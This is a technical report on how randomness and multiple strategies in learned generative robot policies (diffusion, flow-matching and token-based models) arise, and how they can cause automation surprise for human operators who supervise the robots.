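# Random and multimodal action choices in learned robot policies, and how they surprise human operators

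## What operators expect of a robot, and what a generative policy is

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, usually camera images and the positions of its joints, into the actions it takes. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but many robots now run policies learned from recorded examples. A large family of these, called *generative* policies, represents a probability distribution over actions and samples from it whenever the robot needs its next movements. The same robot can therefore do the same task differently on two occasions, even when a person would notice no change in the scene.

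A robot arm reaching for a cup behind a bottle can pass the bottle on the left or the right, and both routes work. Each route is a *strategy*, and a distribution that contains several separate strategies is *multimodal*. An operator who has watched the arm pass on the left ten times in a row will expect it to go left again. If the eleventh sample goes right, the operator's prediction is wrong even though the robot has made no mistake. Roboticists have measured this variety in policies far more often than its effect on operators, so much of what we can say about that effect is inference.

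Statisticians call a strategy in this sense a "mode" of the distribution. Automation researchers use the same word for a machine's operating state, such as autonomous or teleoperated (controlled remotely by a person). In this report, *control mode* means the operating state.

### The operator's work

The operator is the person who supervises the robot, on site or remotely, and can take control of it. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the role back to *supervisory control*, in which a person set goals and a lower-level automatic routine carried them out. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed it for settings where direct control was infeasible, such as those with long signal delays. Later writers distinguished *traded control*, in which person and machine take turns, from *shared control*, in which both contribute to the motion at once.

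In recent work on learned policies, control often alternates between the policy and a human operator. *RoboPrompt* (2026), which proposes a way to steer policies with sparse human input, uses the term "human-in-the-loop deployment" for robots that act on their own while people monitor and correct them. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software monitors the policy and transfers control to the operator when the situation requires it. Control returns to the policy once its proposed actions regain enough support, and the operator's corrections become new training data. In *TEAR* (2026), a system for remote manipulation, visual evidence about the task helps determine when control passes between the policy and a distant operator. Many robots do not yet work this way. In The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense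 says that most humanoids on view are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores.

An operator watching a robot cannot see inside its policy, so they predict what the robot should do next and compare its motion with that prediction. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats this lack of visibility as an obstacle to detecting failures in time and to stepping in before the outcome becomes irreversible.

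To decide whether to step in, the operator has to predict further ahead and judge where the motion will end if nobody interferes. Suppose the hand drifts right on its way to the cup. This may be the start of a good pass to the right of the bottle, or an error that will end with the hand hitting the bottle. An operator who expects a pass on the left will probably mistake a good pass on the right for an error and stop the run. One who has learned that the robot takes both routes may let it continue, and will sometimes wait too long to prevent a collision.

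Part of the difficulty of taking over is mechanical, and good hardware can remove it. In the *AutoIntervene* set-up, the operator holds a pair of "leader" arms while "follower" arms do the work. Under policy control, both pairs receive the same commands and stay aligned, so the operator can start correcting without first repositioning the leader arms. Alignment shows the operator where the robot is, but the operator also needs to know what it was about to do. The correction needed depends on whether the robot's hand is halfway into a pass on the right or has strayed off a pass on the left.

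Long before learned policies, human-factors researchers Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* that people in closely coupled work can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. They wanted an automated partner to act "neither capriciously nor unobservably". In one of their examples, an aircraft's automation can silently compensate for trouble such as ice on a wing until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then takes over late or unprepared.

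### Automation surprise

Aviation also supplied the term *automation surprise* for what happens when the prediction fails. In the cockpit, it means that the autoflight system acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, take the term from *Automation surprises*, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). The 1998 paper draws together their studies of airline pilots, which included conversations, surveys, incident reports and flight simulator sessions. Pilots who described incidents kept asking "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The term can be applied to any automated system and its user.

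In the cockpit, a mismatch first develops between what the crew expects the automation to do and what it is set up to do. A pilot may have made an entry that means one thing in the assumed control mode and another in the real one, or the system may have changed mode on its own, based on its internal logic and sensors. The crew generally notices the mismatch when the aircraft behaves oddly, for instance by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then, little time may remain to recover.

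Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A robot running a generative policy can easily meet all three conditions. It acts for long stretches without instructions. An operator who has only ever seen the hand pass on the left has an incomplete picture of the policy, and an arm with no display of its upcoming motion gives little feedback except the motion itself. This is an argument by analogy, since the evidence comes from trained crews and 1990s cockpit systems.

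In the classic case, the operator is surprised because they are wrong about the control mode. For example, they might reach into the workspace believing that the arm is under teleoperation when it has returned to autonomous control. A better indicator or better training could have prevented the surprise by making the actual mode clear. In the cup-and-bottle case, the operator knows that the arm is under autonomous control throughout, but not whether it will go left or right. The route is not determined until the policy draws its sample, so no indicator could show it before then. Training can teach the operator how often each route occurs, but not which one the arm will take next.

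### Learning from demonstrations

Much of the variety in a policy's actions comes from the people who taught it. In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task many times, often by teleoperating the robot, while a computer records what the robot sensed and which action followed. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions from similar observations. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely known generative policy, describes the simplest form of imitation learning as regression, a mapping from observations to actions. It lists multimodal data among the reasons regression struggles with robots.

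Such data arise unintentionally. One demonstrator habitually moves the hand around the left of the bottle, while another prefers the right. A single demonstrator may alternate out of boredom. The camera images at the start of these recordings look alike, so the training data pair nearly the same observation with two quite different actions.

A policy that has to give one answer will compromise between them. Let *x* be the sideways position of the hand, in centimetres, as it draws level with the centre of the bottle, and suppose half the demonstrations pass at −10 (left) and half at +10 (right). Regression commonly minimises the average squared error, which for an output *x* is

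½(*x* + 10)² + ½(*x* − 10)² = *x*² + 100.

The minimum lies at *x* = 0, in the middle of the bottle. The error there is 100, even though the hand hits the bottle, whereas the error for either successful route is 200. An uneven split does not necessarily help. If 70 per cent of the demonstrations go right, the best single answer moves to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4. That is exactly the edge of a bottle 8 centimetres wide, so the hand would still hit it because the hand has width too.

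The figures are invented, and a real policy can sometimes recover. Its observations include the position of the robot's hand, so if the hand drifts a little to the left, the most similar demonstrations are mostly ones that pass on the left. Their average is again a sensible path. The danger is greatest where the demonstrations have not yet split into left and right passes.

A generative policy avoids the compromise by learning the whole distribution, with a peak at each route and little probability in between, and drawing a sample from it. The policy of Chi and colleagues does this by refining random noise into actions. In one of their tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. From the same position, the tip of the robot can go round the block on either side, and the trained policy went left in some rollouts and right in others. (A *rollout* is one run of a policy on a task from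 start to end.) Averaging would have been worse for the task, but sampling makes the robot harder for an operator to predict than a policy that always steers into the bottle.

Most of the policies discussed here produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. In the scheme of Chi and colleagues, the policy predicts this sequence from the last few steps of observation. The robot carries out the first part without re-planning, and then the policy computes a new sequence from fresh observations. This keeps neighbouring actions consistent with one another and still lets the robot respond to change. If the robot executes eight actions from each chunk at ten actions a second, the policy draws a new sample every 0.8 seconds, so a four-second reach that the operator sees as one movement is the result of five draws.

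### Repeatable, predictable and legible

Engineers and journalists often treat randomness and unpredictability as the same defect. The Standard reported that robot AI systems, like chatbots, do not always behave the same way twice, "which makes them hard to predict". It quoted John Black of Brain Corp objecting that end-to-end models are "non-deterministic" and "a black box". Black has an interest in the comparison because his company sells robots that stick to one task. His two objections are also separate, since making a black-box model deterministic does not reveal how it works.

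A *repeatable* policy gives the same action whenever the input is exactly the same. A *predictable* policy does what a person who knows the task and the scene expects. For example, a policy without randomness might send the hand left when the label on the bottle faces the camera and right when it does not. This policy is repeatable, but an operator who has not worked out the rule will find it erratic. A policy that always passes on the left, along paths that vary at random by a few millimetres, is not repeatable but is unlikely to surprise an operator. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend that a robot's normal motion be smooth and repeatable. Repeatable motion gives an operator a chance to learn from experience, provided the operator can also see the inputs that matter to the policy. They add that a robot can behave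 predictably and still make harmful contact.

People easily confuse *legibility* with predictability. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect that motion, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently from the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with a hand reaching for one of two objects that are close together. The straight path is predictable, but for much of its length it could lead to either object. A path that curves away from the other object reveals the goal early but looks less natural.

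Their mathematical model gives every path ξ a cost *C*[ξ], such as its length, which represents how inefficient the path seems to the observer. The observer expects the path with the lowest cost, and a path's predictability falls with its cost as exp(−*C*[ξ]). The legibility score is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal during the motion, averaged over time with more weight on the early part.

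With a single cup on the table, a pass on either side of the bottle can be legible because the operator already knows the goal. But the operator has to foresee the route, and that can still be unpredictable. Under the model, the operator expects the path of lowest cost. If the bottle stands exactly in the way, the left and right paths have the same cost, so the model no longer gives a single expected path.

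Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online. Those in the predictability part drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated on a seven-point scale how well the two matched. The theoretically predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average, a statistically significant but small effect. They report that the effect held for a simulated dot and for a human arm, although the *p*-value they print for the human arm, 0.28, does not support that and may be a misprint. The effect did not hold for HERB, a two-armed robot, for which the drawings split between straight lines and curved paths. In a follow-up, five people described how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each imagined a different path. One expected the hand to swing wide because it looked too big to fit past the neighbouring object. Another expected a grasp from above.

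The study had only five participants, who were novices rather than trained operators, but the result suggests that expectations about an unfamiliar robot can be multimodal too. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore describe the observer's expectation as a probability distribution, which one could estimate from the motions people would choose or endorse. For the cup and the bottle, an estimate pooled over many people would probably give weight to both sides, though the single operator on duty may expect only one.

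## Where the randomness enters

A robot turns camera images into motor movements through several stages of computation, and randomness can enter at nearly every one. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in a two-armed robot that searches drawers and empties shopping bags. A wrist camera delivers 30 images a second, and the arms report their joint positions 60 times a second. About twice a second, a learned policy uses the newest image and joint positions to compute an action chunk. A controller carries out the chunk by sending the motors 200 commands a second, so each chunk governs about 100 commands.

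Randomness first enters at the camera, whose pixel values fluctuate slightly even when nothing in the scene moves. The software then picks the newest image, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which image that is. The policy's neural network processes the image on a graphics processor (GPU), where rounding errors can vary with the order of the arithmetic. A generative policy also draws random numbers and uses them to compute the chunk. The controller follows a fixed rule, but friction and contact still affect where the hand ends up. Of these sources, engineers add only the policy's random draw deliberately, and how it affects the route depends on the kind of policy.

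### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy begins each chunk with *initial noise*, a block of random numbers as large as the chunk itself. For ten actions of eight numbers each, it makes 80 draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then turns this noise into movements in many small steps. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, give the update for one step, which in slightly simplified notation is

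*A*ₖ₋₁ = *α*ₖ [*A*ₖ − *γ*ₖ *ε*(*O*, *A*ₖ, *k*) + *σ*ₖ*n*ₖ].

Here *A*ₖ is the noisy chunk with *k* steps still to go, and *O* is the recent observations. The network outputs *ε*, its estimate of the noise in the chunk. The fixed numbers *α*ₖ and *γ*ₖ set the size of the correction. The last term adds fresh normal noise *n*ₖ, scaled by *σ*ₖ. After the final step, the robot executes the chunk *A*₀.

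Chi and colleagues built their policy on this scheme, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). It adds noise while trying to remove it because of how the network is trained. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adds a little random noise to recorded actions. Many slightly cleaner chunks could have led to the same noisy one, so reversing a step has a range of right answers. DDPM treats that range as a bell curve. The network's estimate sets the centre of the curve, and the term *σ*ₖ*n*ₖ adds a random offset from it.

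Two runs can therefore start from the same image and the same initial noise and still pass the bottle on different sides. In the early steps the chunk is mostly noise and doesn't yet match either route, so newly drawn random numbers can push it toward either one. *STEP* (2026), a method for speeding up diffusion policies, reports that good actions typically require nearly 100 steps. With 100 steps, generating the 80-number chunk would use up to 8,080 random numbers, 80 at the start and up to 80 at each step.

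The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) can use the same trained network but leaves out the fresh noise. At each step it estimates the finished chunk, then moves to the next noise level by a fixed formula. *A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Confined-Space Parking* (2025), which uses DDIM to park a car, explains that the method preserves the intended distribution of results with fewer steps. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026), this efficiency has made DDIM the standard choice, and with DDIM the initial noise is the policy's only source of randomness.

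An operator would probably notice little difference between the two. A DDIM policy normally draws new initial noise for every chunk, so if the method preserves the distribution as intended, the arm will pass on the left and on the right about as often as before. Engineers benefit because they can reproduce a chunk from its initial noise alone, or hold that noise fixed to reduce the variety.

### Flow-matching policies

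Flow matching also turns noise into actions, but along a smooth path. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Training connects a noise sample *z* to a recorded action *a* with a straight line, *I*ₜ = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*, which runs from the noise at *t* = 0 to the action at *t* = 1. The velocity along this line is *a* − *z*. Many such lines can cross at one point, so the network *b* learns their average velocity there, given the observation *o*.

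To produce an action, the policy draws *z* and solves the differential equation

d*a*ₜ/d*t* = *b*ₜ(*a*ₜ | *o*), with *a*₀ = *z*.

The solution at *t* = 1 is the action chunk. Only the starting point is random, so the observation and the initial noise together determine the chunk. In practice, a computer approximates the solution with a few straight steps, and Pan and colleagues used nine.

The cup and bottle show how a random number becomes a route. Shrink the chunk to the hand's sideways position *x*, with the demonstrations again split evenly between −10 and +10 centimetres. A perfectly trained network would then give the velocity

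*b* = (*m* − *x*)/(1 − *t*),

where *m* is the average of the two destinations, weighted by how likely each is given the current *x* and *t*. At the start both are equally likely whatever the noise, so *m* = 0.

Suppose the policy draws *z* = 0.5. The first of nine steps moves *x* slightly towards the middle, to 0.44. The right-hand route is now the more likely destination, so *m* rises to about 5.5, and the second step moves *x* to 1.08. By the third step *m* is almost 10, and the rest of the path runs straight to +10. A draw of −0.5 gives the mirror-image path, which ends at −10. A single step covering the whole path from *t* = 0 would land on 0 every time, as regression does.

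In this example, the dividing line between left and right is at *z* = 0, and two draws close together on either side of it lead to opposite routes. A real policy draws dozens or hundreds of numbers at once, so the dividing line becomes a surface that is hard to picture. Patil and colleagues observe that nearby points in the noise can lead to substantially different actions. How often a trained policy keeps two separate routes available has to be measured, and Pan and colleagues doubt that it happens much on common benchmarks.

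Some newer policies, such as the *one-step* policies Chen and colleagues work with, learn to map noise to a finished chunk in a single evaluation of the network rather than gradually. They respond faster but still draw the noise at random.

### Policies that output tokens

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a large network already trained on images and text. Many VLAs produce actions the way a chatbot produces words, by choosing one *token* after another from a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest scheme, a token stands for a small range of values for one number, such as the sideways movement of the hand.

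π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a more compact scheme, which Chan and Kao (2026) describe in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. It represents each joint's movement during a chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds off the waves' strengths and compresses the result into tokens. In Chan and Kao's tests, a chunk of ten actions took between 8 and 36 tokens.

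For each position in the sequence, the network gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(ℓᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/*T*).

The *temperature* *T* controls how strongly the policy favours the highest score. Suppose the token that starts a pass on the left has a logit of 2.0, and the token that starts a pass on the right has a logit of 1.0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 73 per cent for left and 27 per cent for right. At temperature 0.5, they are about 88 and 12 per cent. *Greedy decoding* takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling, so it always goes left here. It would do the same if the logits were 2.0 and 1.99, even though sampling at temperature 1 would then choose each side about half the time.

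The policy feeds each chosen token back into the network before it scores the next, so one random choice affects everything after it. In π0-FAST, the first tokens describe the slow waves, which carry the general direction of the movement. To demonstrate this, Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which, and replaced the first tokens with ones that pointed towards a particular block. The robot took the intended block in 38 per cent of trials when they replaced one token, and in every trial when they replaced two. Replacing later tokens had less effect on the direction. A random draw at the same early positions could presumably redirect the arm too, while one near the end would mostly alter fine detail.

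Greedy decoding is common among VLAs of this kind. *Spec-VLA* (2025) describes its use in RT-2 and OpenVLA, two series of models that encode each action as seven tokens for position, rotation and the gripper. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLAs that generate tokens one by one use it. Other VLAs sample their tokens. Chan and Kao write π0-FAST's token choice as a draw from the policy's distribution, and the published procedure for *NAC* (2026) also samples each token. SCALE varies the temperature, so it behaves almost greedily when one token clearly leads and samples more freely when the scores are spread out. An operator might therefore find such a robot consistent in clear situations and variable in ambiguous ones.

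*TBD-VLA* (2026) fills in its most confident tokens first, then computes each number in the action as a probability-weighted average over the possible tokens. This involves no random draw and gives smoother values when the probable tokens are neighbours. If two routes were still open, however, it could produce the same compromise as regression. With a 73/27 split between −10 and +10 centimetres, the average is −4.6 centimetres, and the hand would probably still hit the bottle.

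Many VLAs do not generate movements token by token. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists π0 and RDT-1B among those that use diffusion or flow matching. It describes π0.5 as a hybrid that makes high-level decisions token by token but generates movements in parallel. Pan and colleagues chose to study flow policies partly because companies deploy them. You can't tell from the label "VLA" whether a robot will act at random, because a greedy token policy makes no random draw, while a flow-based one normally makes a new draw for every chunk.

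### Replaying a run

All these policies have a common mathematical form. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller*, write diffusion and flow policies alike as a function of the robot's state and a random input. Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to any policy that samples its actions:

*a* = *f*(*x*, *ε*),

where *x* is the input that the policy received and *ε* now stands for the random numbers it drew. The function *f* contains no chance. For the token policy with the 73/27 split, *ε* can be one number between 0 and 1, with *f* returning "left" below 0.73 and "right" otherwise. If a log shows that the number was 0.81, anyone who runs *f* on the same input will get "right". For a DDPM policy, *ε* must include the noise from every step.

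A log of this kind lets engineers *replay* a run after an incident. Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot's software will produce the same outputs again if its code is deterministic, its modules start in the same state and the log fixes everything else. The log must record the inputs from outside, when each module ran and released its results, the random seeds or sampled outputs, and what the software did when it fell behind, such as skipping a cycle. (A *seed* is the starting number from which a computer generates a sequence of random-looking numbers.) Their system also logs commands from a person teleoperating the robot.

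Suppose the hand struck the bottle. The replay would show which image the policy used and which chunk it computed. Engineers could then rerun the policy on the same image with different random numbers. If 400 of 1,000 new draws also led to a collision, the policy handles that scene badly. If only one did, the collision was a rare draw, though a large fleet of robots will regularly produce rare draws. This comparison works only for a single chunk, because a different chunk would have moved the hand elsewhere and led to images that no camera recorded. To see what would happen after that chunk, engineers would need a simulator or a new test on the robot.

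Logging a seed does not always make a run repeatable, because a program may use random numbers that the seed does not control. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of simulated tests for VLAs, found several such cases. In the RoboTwin benchmark, the same seed could give the robot a different instruction, and the positions of clutter could depend on how many trials had already run. Recording the sampled outputs avoids the problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for models that a robot reaches over the internet, since these may return different outputs for the same request. Their repeatability test gave identical results in 100 runs, but it used a simulated bouncing ball, which is much simpler than a robot with cameras.

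Replay does not help the operator while the robot is moving. Even drawing the random numbers in advance would not reveal the route, because the route also depends on an observation that the robot has not yet made. In the flow-matching example, a draw of −0.3 leads left when the network assigns the two routes equal probability. If the next image raises the probability of the right-hand route to 70 per cent, the dividing line moves from 0 to about −0.52, and the same draw leads right. The operator could learn the route beforehand only if the software computed the chunk and displayed it before the arm moved.

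### Variation without sampling

Runs can still differ without the random draw, and one reason is that computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, so grouping the numbers differently can slightly change the result.

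*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single GPU typically repeats its own results, but that two GPU designs may group the same sum differently. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that results can vary even on one machine if software automatically selects among algorithms or if parallel operations combine results without a fixed order. The grouping can also depend on how many requests a GPU handles together, so a policy that runs alone on the robot's own GPU is easier to repeat than one on a server that many robots share. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that rewriting the software to keep the order fixed reduces the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by about 20 per cent. Engineers who replay an incident on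 a different type of GPU may compute a slightly different chunk, even from a perfect log.

These rounding differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can affect greedy decoding when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how, in a language model, a tiny numerical change can reverse the order of two such tokens, after which the rest of the text may diverge. The same could in principle happen to a robot choosing between tokens for left and right. There is some evidence that near-ties occur in robot data. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that when a model assigned discrete action codes to video frames of robots, between 2.5 and 8 per cent of 10,240 assignments differed between two types of GPU. It did not compare robot movements.

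Small differences can also grow when a system's outputs become its next inputs. *Action Forcing* (2026) reports an example from a model that generates video in chunks. When the same model ran with the same seeds on different GPU hardware, the average pixel value of the frames differed by 0.43 in the first chunk and by 13.08 in the eighth, a factor of 30. A robot has a similar loop, since each movement changes what its camera sees next. Unlike the video model, it receives new images of the real world, which can help it correct an error.

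Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, also note that simulated robot runs do not repeat bit for bit. In their tests, the resulting noise in success rates was small. But a success rate does not record whether the robot passed an obstacle on the left or the right, so it could stay constant while the operator saw the robot change its route.

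Timing introduces larger differences. A camera recording 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. If the policy starts just before an image arrives instead of just after, it uses the previous one. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 1.7 centimetres in that time. Delays vary with the load on the computer, so two otherwise identical runs can use different images. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a difference can change one action, then the observations that follow, and eventually the whole run. They propose an explicit rule for which image each module uses, with a log of the times. This makes a past run reproducible, but the next run may still have different delays.

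The scene also never repeats exactly. Zhao and colleagues name sensor noise as one source of variation but don't measure its effect. Lighting changes, and a person who puts the cup back in "the same place" may miss by a few millimetres. Even a policy that makes no random draws can respond strongly to such changes if the observation is close to the boundary between routes. Wang and colleagues argue against sampling on deployed robots partly because small variations in action can accumulate into unstable contact and inconsistent motion.

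Larger changes can matter a great deal, even within the range covered in training. Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to new positions within that range in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a policy attempts five tasks in a row. One policy, X-VLA, fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. This suggests that two scenes a person would consider equally easy can be quite different for a policy. The result does not measure sensitivity to imperceptible changes, because an operator could have seen that the blocks had moved.

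On a real robot, all these causes act together. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm, and in twelve cases repeated a test with the same trained policy and the same ten object placements. The scores differed between repeats. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable, as one would expect if its sampling added to the variation. But the kinds of policy also differ in other ways, and each repeat on a physical arm brings new camera noise, new delays and small errors in placing the objects. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference came from the random draw.

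## How many strategies trained policies really show

A generative policy can represent several strategies, but a trained one may still use only one of them. Much of the belief that trained policies vary their behaviour comes from Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The 2023 policy of Chi and colleagues went left in some rollouts and right in others, and kept to one side within each rollout. Of the three older methods they compared it with, two favoured one side and the third failed to settle on either.

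Their evidence is a drawing of the robot's paths from one position over 40 steps, using their best-performing *checkpoint* (a copy of the network saved during training). They did not count how often the robot went each way, or show whether a second training run would produce the same mixture. In *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later ran a diffusion policy 50 times from a Push-T position with both sides open and saw "consistent movement patterns". In another of their tasks, the robot could pull the left side of an object or push the right, and over ten runs it favoured one option. They also showed paths without counts, and they had an interest in the result because they were proposing a rival method.

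### Ten policies trained on balanced data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing counts in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*. They placed the T at 180 degrees to its target, so the robot could turn it clockwise or anticlockwise equally easily. About 43% of their 206 demonstrations turned it one way and 57% the other. To remove this imbalance, they filled half of every training batch with mirror images of the other half.

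They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random training seed, and ran each one 50 times. On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's rollouts went in its preferred direction. Eight policies went in only one direction, so the other two must have averaged 88 per cent, because (8 × 100 + 2 × 88)/10 = 97.6. These two took the rarer direction in about six rollouts out of 50. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that all ten policies collapsed to a single strategy, which slightly overstates their counts.

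The preferred direction differed from seed to seed. An asymmetry in the task or the data would have pushed all ten policies the same way, so the preference must have arisen by chance during training.

The same thing happened in their other tasks. In two simulated tasks with four demonstrated strategies each, the standard policies left one of the four unused. On a humanoid robot that could pick up an object with either hand, every rollout used the same hand, although Zhang and colleagues trained only one standard policy for each of the two humanoid tasks.

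### How a strategy disappears

Either the sampling procedure or the trained network could have lost the second strategy. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues built a reference *denoiser*, the part of a diffusion policy that estimates a clean action chunk from a noisy one. They computed it by formula from the demonstrated chunks instead of training a network. With the same sampling procedure, it produced both directions about equally often. Its outputs from 256 samples of initial noise were closest to 174 different demonstrated chunks. Outputs from the trained networks, given the same 256 samples, were closest to an average of 2.6 different chunks, and for three of the ten networks they were all closest to a single chunk. The sampling procedure can therefore preserve both strategies, and the loss occurs in training.

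Their explanation starts with training, which pairs each demonstrated chunk with random noise unrelated to the strategy. Robot actions consist of relatively few numbers, and chunks from different strategies can lie close together. Under heavy noise, a clockwise chunk and an anticlockwise one become hard to tell apart, so the best estimate is close to their average. This is harmless as long as the estimate moves firmly towards one strategy once the noise decreases. In the earlier flow-matching example, the estimated destination moved from the middle of the bottle almost to the right-hand route within three steps.

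Such a rapid change is hard to learn from limited data. If the network learns it only weakly, a small bias from training can send nearly every sample to the same side. In that example, the dividing line between left and right was at an initial noise of 0, so half of the draws fell on each side. If training had put the line at −2, about 97.7 per cent of draws would have led right, even with perfectly balanced demonstrations.

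To measure how strongly the networks distinguish the strategies, Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input in a straight line from the centre of one strategy to the centre of the other and recorded how far the estimated clean action moved. At the noise level where the strategies begin to separate, this *response range* was 4.29 for the reference denoiser and 0.24 for the trained networks, or 5.6 per cent of the reference value.

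Their remedy changes only which noise sample goes with which chunk. For each training batch, the algorithm draws as many noise samples as there are chunks, rescales the chunks to a common spread, and finds the pairing π that minimises the total distance

Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − *ε*[π(*i*)]‖,

where *a*ᵢ is a rescaled chunk and *ε*[π(*i*)] the noise sample paired with it. A standard method called *Hungarian matching* finds this pairing. Suppose a batch holds two chunks, simplified to −1 for anticlockwise and +1 for clockwise, and the noise samples are 0.8 and −0.3. Pairing them in that order gives a total distance of 1.8 + 1.3 = 3.1. Swapping the noise samples gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the algorithm swaps them. Over many batches, the network learns to associate different regions of the noise with different strategies. Nobody has to label the strategies, and the robot still draws its noise in the usual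 way.

With matching, the response range rose to 1.93, about 45 per cent of the reference value, and the second strategy returned.

| Task | Policies trained | Dominant strategy, standard | Dominant strategy, matched | Task score, standard | Task score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 10 | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 3 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 3 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
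| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The number of policies is counted per training method. The score is the share of the target area covered for Push-T and the success rate for the other tasks. Only the pairing changed, so the recovery supports the proposed cause. But the simulated tasks were still some way from an even split, so other causes may contribute.

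Some of the recovered strategies also worked badly. In a QR-code rotation task, the strategy missing from the standard policies returned but succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts, and overall success fell from 86.7 to 73.3 per cent. The timing of the matching also affected the results. Starting it at the beginning of Push-T training reduced coverage to 90.3 per cent. Starting it at the 100th pass through the data, instead of the 50th, left the dominant strategy at 77.3 per cent, because the policies gradually concentrate on one strategy during training.

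Zhang and colleagues treat the collapse as a defect, since a robot that has learned only one route may fail when something blocks it. But the collapse also makes the robot easier to predict. An operator who always expected a Push-T policy to take its usual direction would be wrong in about one in 40 rollouts with standard training and about one in three with matching.

### Tests with averaged noise

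In December 2025, Pan and colleagues had already found little variety in the actions of flow policies. They chose moments when several actions should be possible. In Push-T, the robot stood on the block's axis of symmetry. In Kitchen, a simulated arm could start with more than one of its chores. In Tool-Hang, the robot was about to make a precise insertion, where human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The researchers held the observation fixed, drew many samples of initial noise and plotted the resulting actions. The actions formed a single cluster in each task, and in Push-T every path went to the same side. The Push-T result is the easiest to interpret, because the plots for the other two tasks compressed many dimensions into two, which can distort the distances between points.

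They also compared three ways of choosing an action: starting from zero noise, starting from random noise, and averaging the actions from 64 random noise samples. The table gives the success rates.

| Way of choosing the action | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Zero noise | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| Average of 64 samples | 95% | 97% | 76% |

If a policy often split its samples evenly between two routes, averaging them would steer the robot between the routes, much as regression steers the hand into the bottle. The small drops in success suggest that such splits were rare or did little harm. The test is less sensitive to uneven splits, so it could miss a rare second strategy. If 97.6 per cent of samples were at +10 centimetres and the rest at −10, the average would be +9.5, and the hand would still clear the bottle easily.

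In a third test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so the new data contained no random choices. On the human data, flow policies succeeded in 78 per cent of runs and regression policies in 58 per cent. On the new data, they succeeded in 72 and 64 per cent. Flow policies still did better with no multimodality to learn, which supports the researchers' view that flow's success has other causes. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, and the researchers acknowledge that the human data may contain some hidden multimodality.

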